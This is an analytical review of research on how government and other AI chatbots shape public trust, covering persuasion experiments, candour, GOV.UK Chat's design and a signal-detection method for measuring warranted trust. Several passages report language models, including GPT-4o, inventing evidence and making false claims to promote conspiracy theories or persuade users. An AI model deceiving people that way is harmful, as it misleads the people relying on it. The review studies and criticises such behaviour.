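Trust can spread without any special wording. According to trust-transfer theory, people who trust a familiar party extend that trust to unfamiliar things they associate with it. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* tested this with 318 Chinese citizens, nine in ten of them university-educated. They read good or bad news about the government's performance, then imagined asking either a human or a chatbot for an agency's office hours. People who trusted the government more also trusted its online service more (standardised coefficient 0.36) and saw less risk in using it. The link between trust in the government and trust in the service was stronger when a human provided the service. The 0.36 coefficient relates questionnaire answers to each other, so it doesn't measure the effect of the news.

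Trust in government may even raise trust in domestic chatbots that the government did not build. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. On a five-point scale of emotional trust, people with low trust in institutions rated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 0.09 points higher than ChatGPT, while people with high trust in institutions rated it 0.43 points higher. Many respondents were young students, and because they were surveyed only once, the study cannot show which kind of trust came first.

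In the Estonian study *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025), 1,058 people read about someone using a government "virtual assistant" to get information on renewing a passport, and then to find medical help. Trust in government did not predict whether people would use such an assistant in either scenario. In the passport scenario, the best predictor was how useful they thought the assistant was, while in the medical one it was their trust in technology. Whether the assistant explained its decisions made no significant difference.

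This does not refute trust transfer, because people may use an assistant they do not much trust. The analysis also compared people with similar views of technology and of the assistant's usefulness. If trust in government works by making an assistant seem useful, that comparison would hide most of the effect. Estonians are used to dealing with the state online, and may judge a new chatbot much as they would a new form.

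For an agency that hopes its chatbot will build trust, the transfer of trust from assistant to institution matters more than the reverse. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting Humans or Bots?* found that when an AI service fails, people tend to hold the government responsible instead of the AI. They are also more likely to generalise from one AI's failure to other AI systems than from one human's failure to other humans, so a bad chatbot in one city might make people warier of another city's chatbot.

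A claimant who gets a wrong deadline from an agency's assistant can reasonably think less of the agency, since a well-run agency would probably have tested the assistant and fixed the error. She learns less about the agency from a correct deadline, because almost any agency can buy a good model.

### What makes an AI's arguments persuasive

The largest experiments on argument are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion between these people and a control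 group who had no persuasive conversation.

A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling and other techniques did less well than facts and evidence, and two well-known ones, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic questions and shared experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

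The researchers also trained software to predict which replies would change people's minds. The model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table compares this method with other changes.

| What changed | Persuasion | Accuracy of the AI's claims |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | Up 2.3 points | In GPT-4o's March 2025 version, accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% |
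| Choosing replies by their predicted effect, in open-source models | Up 2.3 points | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | Up 3.5 points | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | Up 1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if the later training was the same |
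| Tailoring to the individual | Up 0.4 points | – |

Combining the best methods would move the average person by an estimated 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points. In those conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the experiments.

The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model told to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts giving false ones. A benefits agency that told its assistant to "reassure claimants with evidence" might also get false claims, particularly if its website contained little evidence.

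These experiments concerned political opinions, so they do not show how far an AI could raise trust in a public body. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain long, fact-filled political conversations outside a paid study. A claimant whose income depends on her appeal has more reason to keep reading. But she may be harder to persuade if she is suspicious, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

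Views about well-known candidates seem harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

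### Facts against conspiracy theories

Belief in conspiracy theories is related to trust in institutions, because many of these theories accuse a government of deceiving the public. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Participants first described the theory and their evidence for it, and the AI then responded to that evidence.

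To find out why this worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, roughly halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only making the AI persuade without factual evidence or arguments weakened the effect substantially.

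This is encouraging for public bodies with good evidence on their side. An assistant could say openly that its purpose is to correct a mistaken belief about how the agency handles appeals, and then give the figures. Disclosing that purpose might make the message only slightly less persuasive, so the message would come close to passing the disclosure test.

The single message about a conspiracy theory answered the reader's own reasons for believing it, which may be why it worked. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a static 200-word message, but that message did not respond to anything the reader had said. The shorter replies worked too, so relevance may matter more than the number of facts when someone's belief rests on particular pieces of evidence.

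### The same method in reverse

Factual claims persuade people whether or not they are true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued against the theory with some people and for it with others. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

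In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued against a theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for one. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and confidence fell to 10%. Corrections generally left people believing the theories less than they had at the start.

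People also liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, found it less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the AI that promoted a theory was agreeing with them. An agency that judges its assistant by satisfaction ratings could easily reward the same behaviour.

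When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of clearly false claims it made while promoting theories fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% in the previous experiment. Promoting the theories, which were mostly false, still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before. Some of that rise may have come from the remaining false claims, and some from paltering (misleading people with true statements). Arguing against the theories still reduced belief by 11 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

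### How long the change lasts

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 36% to 42% of the change in people's political opinions remained a month after they talked with GPT-4o. The effect on conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study lasted longer, perhaps because the conversations addressed each person's own reasons for the belief.

Mitchell Linegar and colleagues measured confidence in an institution directly in *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (2024). Before that year's presidential election, they showed some of 4,293 registered American voters articles, produced with an AI's help, that warned about false rumours and explained how elections work. Readers believed the rumours less for at least a week, and those in both parties became more confident in the integrity of elections. A conversation that answered each voter's doubts might have had a different effect.

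For an agency, a lasting effect is desirable only if its record stays good, since warranted trust would fall if the record got worse.

### Whether the trust depends on performance

Few of these experiments come close to the test Jacovi and colleagues proposed, which is to change performance and measure trust again. Zhang and Nie held the government's handling of each case constant, and trust still rose. The Queensland trial did vary something drivers had reason to value, since officers actually explained themselves and listened. That can warrant trust in how officers treat drivers, but not in the police force as a whole.

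Most of the other experiments cannot settle the question. The flood-barrier dispute had no correct answer by design, and many of the political issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used are matters of opinion. In the election experiment, beliefs about the rumours became more accurate, which is a good sign. But the experiment did not compare well-run elections with badly run ones, so it could not show whether confidence would have risen less for the badly run ones.

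*Trusting Humans or Bots?* varied what people read about the government's performance, but its main results concern how different kinds of trust are related. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied an AI persuader's track record, which is evidence about the assistant, not about an institution behind it.

The conspiracy experiments come closest, because the AI's position was usually true when it argued against a theory and usually false when it argued for one. With ordinary GPT-4o, the true side's advantage was about 1 point (12.9 against 11.9), too small to distinguish from chance. When the model was instructed to be truthful, the advantage was more than 6 points (11.0 against 4.6).

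Suppose a similarly truthful assistant raised claimants' confidence by 11 points at a good appeals office and by 4.6 at a bad one. About 6 of the 11 points would depend on how the office performs. The rest would be engineered, since claimants would gain them even at the bad office.

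## Does candour cost an institution trust?

An official at the benefits agency may want its assistant to be honest but worry that candour will drive people away from services that would help them. If the assistant tells the woman whose payment stopped that the agency sometimes loses files, and that its own answers about deadlines are sometimes wrong, she may decide the agency is hopeless and never appeal. Somebody else may skip a vaccination or not vote. If candour has these effects, a little engineered confidence might seem kinder.

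The worry is that candour will make people trust the agency less and make them less likely to take its advice or use its services. These are separate predictions, and one can be right when the other is wrong. If the assistant tells the woman that tribunals overturn more than half of the decisions claimants take to them, she has less reason to trust the agency's decision but more reason to appeal against it.

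### Admitting drawbacks

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. The experiments compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with open ones that disclosed either its good features or its bad ones. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

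So the official is right that candour can lower acceptance, but wrong to assume that it must lower trust or that soothing people avoids the problem. Some of the drop in acceptance may also be reasonable. In Medical Xpress' *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen calls the hesitancy that openness causes "reason-based". Someone who becomes less keen on a vaccine after learning its drawbacks is responding to evidence, though her decision may harm her if she gives a rare side effect too much weight.

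Ratcliff et al. (2024) found that openness could also reduce trust. People read a news article about vaccine research, with or without hedges about how certain the findings were. Those who read the hedged version had less favourable attitudes to the vaccine, were less inclined to get it, and trusted the scientists and the reporting less. The effects varied with readers' beliefs about knowledge and how much they wanted to hear about uncertainty. Calling the study a preprint, a paper that other scientists have not yet reviewed, made no difference, and participants had a limited understanding of the term.

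The two results may differ because the messages contained different kinds of admission. An authority that names a definite side effect shows that it knows its subject and is willing to share bad news. A hedge suggests that the experts do not know, which readers may see as incompetence.

Trust can also rise while the behaviour an institution wants declines. Cao and Athey (2024) ran a field experiment with 14,000 registered American voters in the two weeks before midterm elections, aiming to reduce partisan fears and raise trust. Trust rose by 5 percentage points, but turnout fell by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. They suggest that moderates who felt reassured saw less need to vote. Similarly, the woman with the appeal went without an adviser because she felt reassured. An agency that wants people to act therefore cannot assume that raising their trust will help.

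### Admitting uncertainty

Public bodies often have to give figures they are unsure of. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how admitting this uncertainty affects trust. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence explaining that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives their average trust on a seven-point scale.

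| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not lower trust in the writers, and the small drop in trust in the number could have been chance. The sentence lowered trust in both. Across four experiments with a total of 4,249 people, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and barely changed trust in its source, while describing the uncertainty in words lowered both more. This held even for figures on migration, a subject that divides the British public. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

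Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers of a live article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range recognised that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did.

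Someone who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be wrong has good reason to rely on it a little less once she learns that it might be, so a slight loss of trust in the number is not a failure of communication. The aim is for trust to match the evidence, which makes another result more worrying. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, with no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. Readers noticed that the writers had admitted uncertainty, but not how much. They may have had no way to tell whether the range was wide or narrow, so an agency that publishes a margin of error should also explain whether it is large for that kind of figure.

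Putting the word "estimated" before a number did not make people think the number was less certain. An agency could therefore add the word to every statistic and wrongly believe that it had conveyed the uncertainty to readers.

Averages also hide disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of participants, but dishonest and incompetent to 8% to 20%. An assistant that gives everyone the same candid answer will put some people off.

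Candour also requires the doubt to be real. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old version clearly stated that there was no link, and the new one emphasised that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read one version or the other, or were in a control group. People who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less, according to The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines*. The research on this question is fairly clear, so the new wording misrepresented it. An assistant trained to sound humble could make the same mistake by hedging about an exact legal deadline.

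### Explaining the safeguards

An agency can also answer suspicion by explaining how it prevents the failures people fear. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the United States and Brazil, where defeated presidents had spread false claims of election fraud.

Before the 2022 midterm elections, 3,772 Americans read one of three sets of articles. One set explained safeguards, such as checks on postal ballots and the certification of voting machines, and warned readers about false rumours. Another reported that Republican judges and officials had accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020, and the third covered unrelated subjects such as sauces and hiking. Among those who read the unrelated articles, 71.8% thought that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 75.4% of those who read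 about safeguards and 76.1% of those who read about the Republicans. The differences were larger among Republican participants. Their share was 32.5% with the unrelated articles, 38.5% with the safeguard articles and 43.8% with the articles about Republican judges and officials. Some effects of the safeguard articles on beliefs about fraud were still detectable in later surveys.

The Brazilian experiment, with 2,949 participants, took place in February 2023, weeks after supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed the Congress building. Among participants who read unrelated articles, 56.6% were confident in the 2022 election, compared with 63.4% of those who read about safeguards and 64.2% of those who mostly read statements by Bolsonaro's allies. The safeguard articles did more than the allies' statements to reduce belief in fraud and to help people tell true claims about elections from false ones.

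The researchers then went back to the American participants and removed the warning about politically motivated rumours from some copies of the safeguard articles. The articles without the warning improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while those with it had no detectable effect on any of the six, although the two versions seldom differed by more than chance could explain. Both versions improved factual knowledge. Belief in false claims about elections fell from 19.5% to 10.6% without the warning and to 12.3% with it. Carey and colleagues conclude that the factual information produced the improvements. This is a reason for an assistant to explain how the agency checks its decisions and to leave out remarks about its critics' motives.

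But these articles answered false rumours with true descriptions of procedure and contained no admissions of error. They show that explanation can help an institution that has been unfairly accused, but not what would happen if election officials also listed the ballots they had lost. A description of a safeguard is also weaker evidence than a record of results, because a page about certified voting machines will reassure readers just as well after officials stop certifying them, unless somebody updates it.

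The effect may also be weaker outside surveys, where nobody has to read to the end. In the Carey experiments, readers had to stay on each page for ten seconds and answer a question about it. Thad Kousser and colleagues studied a campaign during the 2024 presidential election among roughly 148,000 voters around Houston, Texas. A computer model had identified these voters as conservatives likely to doubt the election's administration. About half received videos, text messages, postcards and advertisements on how officials protect Texas elections. Among some 6,400 voters who answered a survey, the campaign did not raise most measures of trust, though it may have slightly raised trust in postal voting, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. An assistant falls between the two settings, since people come to it with a question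 and probably want to read the answer.

### The case for benevolent persuasion

Low trust can lead to deaths. *Predictors of Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that in American surveys, 55% of people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines did not trust the government to ensure the vaccines were safe and effective. Many of them turned down a vaccine that would have protected them. The harm is less dramatic at benefits agencies, where a man who wrongly believes that applying for help will trigger an investigation of his family may go without money for food. If a soothing answer would get him to apply, it seems almost callous to insist that his trust be warranted.

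The philosopher of science Stephen John gave a more general argument in 2018 against treating openness as a duty of science communication. On his view, many people have a false picture of how science works. They expect researchers to agree with one another and to follow the evidence without ambition or argument, which is not how good science ordinarily works. So when people see how scientists actually work, as they did after the 2009 leak of climate researchers' emails, they judge it by that picture and conclude that the science is bad, and openness lowers their trust in a source that deserved it.

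A good benefits agency could lose trust by disclosing its error rate. Suppose it gets 7% of its decisions wrong and similar agencies get 12% wrong. A claimant who assumes that a competent office would get 1% wrong will think the agency is dreadful when she should think it is good.

This is a strong objection to publishing bare facts, but a weaker one to candour. The agency can correct the claimant's mistake by giving her the 12% as well. John's argument is strongest when there is no room to explain, as on a poster. An assistant can explain a figure, answer questions about it, and explain it again in simpler words.

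The other difficulty is that the institution usually decides for itself whether it deserves the trust it is about to encourage. Officials who are sure that their appeals process is fair will feel entitled to soothe people about it, whether or not they are right. The assistant also has no need to soothe the man who fears an investigation, because if applying does not trigger one, it can tell him so and show him the rule.

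Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and three colleagues gave scientists the opposite advice to John's in *Nature* in 2020. They recommended informing people instead of persuading them, by giving the harms with the benefits, disclosing uncertainty, describing the quality of the evidence, and answering likely misinformation in advance. Three of the five had also written the paper on uncertain numbers with van der Bles, so the advice and some of the evidence for it come from the same people.

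Cambridge researchers compared persuasive messages with balanced ones in two British experiments, one about COVID-19 vaccines and the other about nuclear power. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, people who began neutral or opposed found the balanced messages more trustworthy and were less inclined to resist them. Persuasive messages therefore lost the most trust among the people they most needed to reach. Informing people also didn't seem to reduce acceptance much. The Communication Initiative's *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* describes two further experiments in which such information made little difference to people's intentions.

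Institutions can lose more trust when they sound certain and are later contradicted than when they admit uncertainty from the start. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked. Some read a version that expressed certainty, others read one that admitted uncertainty, and all then read conflicting information. People who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government and became less willing to be vaccinated, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. Stedtnitz et al. found something similar with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving a range for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not put people off, and when the results were worse than expected but inside the range, people who had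 seen the range kept more of their confidence.

People who feel that officials have managed them may also come to distrust vaccines in general. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61% of that group felt that key information had been missing. People can misjudge why they hold a view, so some respondents may have blamed officials for doubts they already had.

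Persuasion is easiest to defend when a single decision is urgent and the evidence is already clear. A benefits agency is rarely in that position. It deals with the same people for years, and they will find out how it handled their appeals.

### How GOV.UK Chat tried to lower misplaced trust

Many chatbots carry a line warning that they can make mistakes. It probably does little harm to trust, but it may do little else. In an online experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer gave them little they could use. It had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers, and only a very small one on how objective it seemed.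 More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the sources, but excluding these participants did not change the results. In a second experiment, 1,059 people rated a human scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and a chatbot giving the same information 5.11, so they were not blindly trusting the machine.

The British government's website team faced a harder version of this problem because people already trusted the GOV.UK name on its assistant. The team built a prototype in 2023 and invited 1,000 people to try it. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the responses useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. It also reports that some users "underestimated or dismissed" the risk of errors because of the brand's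 credibility.

The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some of these users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought the answers must be right because they came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would notice any mistake. The last belief is particularly risky because people usually ask the government about a rule when they do not know it.

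The designers tried several versions, some deliberately provocative, to find out which features people were reacting to. They found that users took GOV.UK's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. The team therefore made the chatbot look different from the rest of the site, with an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". It avoided pictures of robots and magic, which can hide how the technology works. The new look also protected the GOV.UK brand from the chatbot's mistakes. Not all of it discouraged trust, though, because users said yellow made the chatbot feel friendlier, and friendliness is also a trust cue.

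The chatbot showed links below its answers, under the heading "check this answer", to the pages it had used. The links began as a list for the developers, who noticed that users followed them for more detail or reassurance. They are a safeguard because a claimant can compare the answer with the official rule before acting on it. But the team also found that people treated the pages as a sign of credibility, so the links may reassure people who never open them.

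The GOV.UK Chat team tried several ways of warning users about the chatbot's errors. Short text on the start page did not work well enough, and neither did a separate page headed "before you start". The team then had the chatbot deliver its warnings one at a time, as timed messages, and ask users to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained that a language model can invent information and present it confidently. After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be wrong. This was much higher than in earlier tests, but the team had worded the question slightly differently in those tests, which may explain some of the improvement.

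The team described errors as a universal limitation of generative AI so that users would not think them specific to GOV.UK Chat. That was true, and it may have prevented unfair comparisons with other chatbots. But it would not help a claimant decide how much to rely on this one, because for that she needs its error rate, preferably for questions like hers. A reader from Wirral Council complained under the post that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product was not good enough, and suggested waiting until it was.

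In two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web and 641 people asked 2,670 in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that when the website lacks a full answer, the chatbot should either give a partial answer that is labelled as incomplete or give no answer.

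User satisfaction hardly moved. In the original trial, which invited 1,000 users, just under 65% of the 157 people surveyed were satisfied. In the app, 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people responded to the survey. The samples are too small and too different for a firm conclusion, and people may expect more of chatbots than they did in 2023. Still, an agency that watched only its satisfaction score would have missed its assistant's improvement and might also miss a decline.

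The team then shortened the warnings. In a reply to a reader in March 2026, the lead product manager explained that the app version had three key messages: what the chatbot is for, a prompt to double-check answers, and how the service uses people's conversations. Shorter warnings may well be better, since people skip long ones, and users in 2026 know more about AI than they did in 2024. But the methods the team listed for the app pilot covered usage, answer quality, answer speed, observation of 12 users, and the small survey of motivation, usefulness and satisfaction. The team did not describe any of these as a test of whether people understood that the answers could be wrong. The 80% figure comes from the longer messages, and the team may not know the equivalent figure for the shorter ones.

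GOV.UK Chat became available in the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and the government launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced the launch, describes the service as rooted in "clarity, accuracy and trust". It says the chatbot will make clear when users should check the original guidance, but does not give the 90% figure. At that rate, about one in ten answers would fall short of the standard.

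### What an honest demonstration contains

Openness can raise trust, as it did in the vaccine experiments, so an agency could use it tactically. It might admit that its hold music is annoying, which almost any agency could do, and say nothing about its appeals. The table uses invented facts to compare such admissions with statements that would help the woman whose payment was stopped.

| What she needs | What any agency could say | What would help her |
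|---|---|---|
| Performance | "We get the great majority of decisions right." | "Last year we stopped 50,000 payments. Claimants took 3,000 of these decisions to a tribunal, which overturned 1,600." |
| Known failures | "No system is perfect." | "In March, auditors found that one of our offices was not reading medical evidence. It has not finished rechecking those cases." |
| Sources | "This answer uses official information." | Links to the tribunal's statistics and the auditors' report |
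| A way to act | "Contact us if you have any concerns." | The last day to appeal, the form, a number that a person answers, and a free advice service |

Performance figures need denominators because the same record can look excellent or terrible without them. The tribunal overturned 53% of the decisions that reached it, but only about 3% of all decisions to stop a payment. An agency would naturally quote the 3% and a campaigner the 53%. Neither is the agency's error rate, since many people with good cases never appeal, and the people who do appeal probably have stronger cases than most. The assistant should give her all three numbers and explain this. It should also give figures for similar agencies where they exist, because people find it hard to judge a number on its own.

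The known failures an agency discloses should include the assistant's own errors, broken down by subject. An assistant that is 90% accurate overall might be 97% accurate on driving licences but only 70% accurate on disability payments, so the overall figure could mislead someone asking about disability payments. The agency should also say what it has not measured, so that people do not take a lack of recorded errors as evidence that there are none.

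At least one source should come from outside the agency. A link to the agency's own page lets her check the assistant's summary, but she needs the tribunal's or the auditors' figures to check whether the page itself is accurate.

Being able to reach a person matters most when everything else has failed. When GOV.UK Chat launched, it could not hand users over to a department's staff, though the team was working on it. A claimant who knows the deadline, has the form and has somebody to call can challenge a decision even if she believes nothing the assistant says about how fairly the agency treats people.

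## How can the effect on citizens be measured?

Suppose the benefits agency puts an assistant on its website, and a year later the share of claimants who trust the agency to decide appeals fairly has risen from 55% to 80%. The appeals office may be good, and claimants may have underrated it until the assistant showed them its record. Or the office may be bad, and the assistant may have reassured claimants anyway. The survey result would be 80% in either case, because the survey only measures claimants' trust and includes no data on the appeals themselves.

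If the agency gave the assistant to a random half of its claimants, it could rule out other explanations for a rise in trust, such as a change of government, and show that the assistant had caused it. The agency still would not know whether the claimants were right to trust it more, and a more careful survey would not help much. To learn whether trust depends on the agency's record, researchers have to vary trustworthiness too, as Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

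### A good agency and a poor one

The experiment needs two agencies whose records the researchers know. For example, the good agency might decide 90% of appeals on time and grant 90% of sound claims, and the poor one 50% of each. The researchers randomly assign half the participants to each agency without telling them which kind it is. Within each half, some people talk to the agency's assistant and the rest read a neutral fact sheet, which makes four groups.

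The assistant should have the same facts as the fact sheet and the same system prompt at both agencies. Any difference between the groups then comes from how the assistant uses the facts. If it had only the agency's brochure, people could not tell the agencies apart even if the assistant were honest. Many real assistants have little more than that, so a separate version of the experiment could test this case.

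Afterwards, participants estimate how likely the agency is to decide on time and to get the decision right. Then they make a choice that can cost them money. Jacovi and colleagues argue that there is no trust to measure where people risk nothing, so asking whether they trust a system with a trivial task is pointless. The researchers could give each participant a sound claim worth £10 and offer an adviser for £1, with whose help the chance of success is 90% at either agency. Participants who turn the adviser down are relying on the agency. Doing so saves them £1 at the good agency, where their chance is 90% anyway, but cuts their expected takings from £8 to £5 at the poor one.

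Studies of chatbots already use people's choices to measure trust. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026), 132 students in Shanghai received 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and decided how many to invest on the advice of Tobi, a chatbot from an invented company. A research assistant in a nearby room typed Tobi's lines. Students invested more when Tobi talked like a friend than when it talked like a servant, although everyone had the same preset losses in the fourth and sixth rounds. Because Tobi's track record was the same for all the students, the study could show that a friendly manner raised trust, but not whether it made people worse at judging when to trust.

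None of the methods is new. Researchers already test trust questionnaires by varying how trustworthy a system is. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) showed people videos of AI systems behaving well or badly, including a chatbot that said the sky was brown and 50 was bigger than 5,000. Yet no published study appears to have varied an agency's record and let people talk to its assistant, although Gulati and Oliver have called for research that measures the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and how far they meet ethical and other standards for AI.

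The closest design is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which varied the assistant's own track record. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the main comparison, the advisor was an AI that was either right about all of the first four (helpful) or wrong about all four (unhelpful). When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Claimants seldom get such feedback, so they may be no better at judging an agency's AI.

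### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates two things that a trust survey combines. Discrimination is how well people's trust distinguishes agencies that deserve it from those that do not. Response bias is how ready people are to trust in general, whether or not the agencies deserve it.

Let H be the share of people who rely on the good agency and F the share who rely on the poor one. Then discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and response bias, written c, are:

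d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

The formulas rest on a simple model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated aids. Each person forms an impression of how sound the agency is. These impressions vary, but the good agency looks better on average, and d′ is the distance between the two agencies' averages. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell the agencies apart. People rely on an agency if their impression of it clears some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold. A negative c means that they lean towards trusting, and a positive c means that they lean against it.

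The table gives invented results for the fact sheet and for two possible assistants.

| What people used | Rely on the good agency (H) | Rely on the poor agency (F) | Average reliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact sheet | 80% | 30% | 55% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Soothing assistant | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Assistant that explains the record | 90% | 20% | 55% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

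For the fact sheet, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37 using unrounded values. The soothing assistant raises average reliance by 25 points, but d′ falls by almost half, and most of the new trust goes to the agency that doesn't deserve it. The assistant that explains the record helps people more than anything else in the table, but it leaves average reliance unchanged, so a trust survey would show no effect.

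d′ is a better measure than the simpler difference H − F, which can also shrink merely because people become more willing to trust. If everyone who read the fact sheet lowered their threshold for trust by the same amount, H might rise to 95% and F to 61%. The difference would drop from 50 points to 34, but d′ would still be 1.37, because people would distinguish between the agencies as well as before.

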